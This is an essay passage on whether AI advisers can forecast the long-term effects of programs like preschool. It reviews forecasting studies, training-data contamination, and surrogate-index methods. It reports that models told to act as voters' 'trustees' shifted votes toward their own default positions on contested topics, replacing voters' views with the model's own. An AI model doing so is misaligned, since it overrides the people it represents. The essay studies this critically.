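Life-cycle theory is a useful standard because economists have good data on pay and investment returns and broadly agree on the principles. Theories of childhood programs are much less settled. A grader who accepted Heckman's account of noncognitive skills would reward different recommendations from one who expected gains to last only if they helped a child get into a better school. Graders could still use theory to catch simple errors, such as treating a posttest gain as permanent.

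### Telling a model to think long term

Simply instructing a model to consider people's long-term interests is cheaper than any of these methods. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested this on 100 fictional American voters. As a "delegate", the model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a "trustee", it estimated how well each outcome would serve the voter, in one version by scoring six consecutive five-year periods. The researchers combined the scores as follows:

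total = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Each u is the score for one period, and an α near 1 gives distant years almost the same weight as the present. The trustee voted for the option with the higher total.

Giving the long term more weight brought the votes closer to expert opinion on topics where experts largely agree. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested topics, it brought the votes closer to the model's default position, meaning the one it took when no voter was mentioned. GPT-4o's agreement with its default position rose from 63% to 83%, and average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

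The improvement on expert topics may have the same cause as the bias on contested ones. Every model's default position already matched the experts' position on topics where experts agree, so a model that replaced the voter's views with its own would produce both results. The instruction also gives the model no new information about the future. A model advising on preschool and told to think long term would still have to guess whether the gains last, and its guess could reflect its general attitude to public preschool.

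### Forecasting the results of trials

The quality of long-term advice depends on the forecasts behind it, and developers can train models directly on forecasting. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that stores a model's predictions about real events, waits for the outcomes, and then uses them to reward and update the model. Over successive rounds, three AI agents became more accurate and better at judging their own uncertainty. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports similar gains. This approach needs a steady supply of events with known outcomes, but trials of social programs are slow and produce few results.

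Even without such training, current models forecast trial results well. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models researchers' registered study plans and asked them to predict the effects. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers released after its training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for a benchmark that predicted the average effect in the other papers.

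Two studies supplied 594 of the 862 questions. One tested whether nursing homes discriminated in admissions, and the other gave people newspaper subscriptions during Brazil's 2022 elections. The plans for both studies included pilot results, which could have made forecasting easier. But when Vivalt removed every paper with pilot results, Astra's average squared error was still lower than the benchmark's (0.023 versus 0.038).

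The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75 to 83% of the time. Wider ranges went with larger errors, so an official could use the width of the ranges to decide where a new trial would be most informative.

The same accuracy may not hold for effects in adulthood. Vivalt doesn't report accuracy by length of follow-up, and many of the studies were short, such as survey experiments and a three-month trial of AI help with drafting patents. Only two of Astra's questions came from a two-year trial of an AI tutor, and none of the papers followed children into adulthood. Even if the median error stayed at 0.053 SD for twenty years, it would be larger than the average adult effect of 0.04 SD that Hart and colleagues found. Part of the error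 is noise in the trials, but forecasts this accurate would still often fail to distinguish a slightly helpful program from a useless one.

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, got much worse results when they asked models to imitate individual participants. They used two completed trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one in Ghana and one in Sweden. In the part of the Swedish trial set aside for testing, a cash payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related trials and surveys estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

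Training on a small pilot sample from the same trial made the simulated vaccination rates realistic, but the models mostly reproduced the pilot's treatment effects, including its errors. Their forecasts of the effects were no better than predicting no effect. The trials were too noisy to rule out that the models had learned something. But simulated hindsight has to predict what a program changes, and this study shows that a simulator can closely match observed behavior without being able to predict those changes.

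The two studies are compatible. Batistoni and colleagues used older and smaller models than Astra and had them simulate people one at a time, while Vivalt asked for the effects directly and measured accuracy over many studies. For now, asking a strong model for the effect seems more promising than estimating it from simulated participants.

Human forecasts offer a comparison for AI advice. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects. People overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Most research of this kind doesn't test long horizons. In the Manifund proposal *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, David Rhys Bernard proposed measuring how accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens. In an experiment along these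 lines, 511 people forecast short-run and long-run effects in seven trials with at least five years of data. Experienced forecasters and academics did better than lay people.

### Why Perry and Boston make poor tests

An AI model could be asked the same questions, or asked which preschools of the 1960s were worth expanding, and its answers could be checked against the known results, but those results were probably in its training data. Perry's results at age 40 came out in 2005 and appear in many articles. A model that is given the children's fading IQ scores and predicts fewer arrests may simply be reproducing the published finding. Removing the program's name hardly helps, because details such as the enrollment of 123 children in Michigan in the 1960s still identify it.

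A correct forecast of a published result doesn't prove skill, because the model may have seen the result in training. In the vaccination study, GPT-4o put the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, which is closer to the published estimate than to the 4.7 points in the test data. That looks like recall, though Batistoni and colleagues couldn't inspect GPT-4o's training data. A wrong forecast doesn't rule out exposure either. They could inspect OLMo 2's training data and found that it contained the Swedish trial, yet OLMo 2 did not reproduce the trial's results.

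The people who design the test also know the answers, so they could keep adjusting an AI adviser's instructions until it approved Perry and rejected Tennessee, without making it any better at judging a new program. Famous cases are also unusual. An adviser that learned from Perry and Boston to predict late benefits after weak test scores would do well on both, but it would also recommend funding ordinary programs that don't work.

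Vivalt shows what a cleaner test involves. The results have to appear after the model's training data ends, the questions have to come from documents that don't contain the results, and the model must have no access to the web. She also searched for early leaks and excluded whole papers because seminar abstracts, slides or reports had revealed some of their findings. As a further check, she removed the papers whose results each model had forecast best, up to half the sample, and the models still beat the benchmark.

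Developers could run a clean test of long-run forecasts on existing programs. They could ask their models now to predict unpublished results, such as adult outcomes from Tennessee's trial and the Head Start Impact Study, store the answers, and score them when the results appear. The test would need forecasts for several horizons and a simple benchmark, such as predicting that the effect a year after the posttest will be half the posttest effect. It would also need many programs, because a model could easily be right about two or three by luck.

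### Learning a policy from early signs and checking it later

A developer can also train on a surrogate index, provided somebody later compares it with the real outcome. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes doing this at The Boston Globe to decide which digital subscribers should get a discount. In August 2018, the newspaper ran an experiment with about 45,000 subscribers, cutting the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks for a random group. The researchers used six months of payments and reading habits to predict each subscriber's long-term revenue, then learned a rule for choosing who should get the discount.

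Once the long-term revenue was known, the researchers learned a second rule from the actual figures. It performed about as well as the first rule, which did better than one learned from short-term results alone. The researchers estimate that their approach earned the newspaper $4 to 5 million more over three years than its usual practice would have.

Choosing who gets a discount requires less accuracy than estimating the discount's exact effect. If the index predicts half the true benefit for everyone, it still ranks people in the same order. Yang and colleagues show that learning a good targeting rule requires somewhat weaker assumptions than estimating the average effect. They also kept some random assignment when they applied the rule to new subscribers, so they could tell if it stopped working.

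This is a good model for an AI adviser, but it is easier to apply to newspapers than to preschools. Early payments are part of a newspaper's long-term revenue, just as early jobs were part of the long-term outcome in GAIN, and a newspaper can observe results for tens of thousands of subscribers within a few years. For a preschool, the developer would have to start by checking intermediate outcomes such as high school graduation.

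### What officials and developers can do now

An AI adviser should state a horizon for every benefit it claims. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that old long-range forecasts were often too vague to judge. Nobody can score the claim that a preschool "pays off in the long run", but anyone with the records can check a forecast that it will raise college enrollment by two to six points by 2045. For a program with a posttest effect of 0.30 SD, the adviser could write:

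| Horizon | Forecast (SD) | Basis | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program end | 0.30 | Measured in a trial | Repeat the test in the new program |
| One year later | 0.15 | Half the posttest effect | Give both groups the same test again |
| Adulthood | 0.07, possibly zero | Average pattern in 29 childhood programs | Graduation, college and earnings records |

Governments can also expand a program in stages and admit people by lottery while places are scarce. A four-year-old who loses a preschool lottery will be too old to enter the next year, so the first group of losers is still a valid comparison twenty years later, even if every child after them gets a place. Job training is harder to test this way because people who lose one lottery can join the program later. Several districts may need to pool their results, since a trial needs about 12,500 children, split evenly between lottery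 winners and losers, for an 80% chance of detecting an adult effect of 0.05 SD.

Officials should stage the expansion even when the early results look good, because an effect can change a great deal after the first measurement. The effect in Tennessee declined, but effects can also grow. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) reports that in an experiment with customers of a delivery service, the effect on customers' value to the company grew from 0.9% in the first week to more than 4% by the fourth, and averaged 5.8% in weeks 14 to 17.

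Finally, governments should commit to the follow-up before they know the first results. They should specify the outcomes, dates and method of analysis, set aside money, and get permission to use school and employment records. Committing early prevents funders from paying only for follow-ups of programs that start well, and makes it harder for researchers to pick the most flattering outcome afterward. The plan should also record the AI adviser's forecasts, so that the developer can use them and the results to train and test later models.
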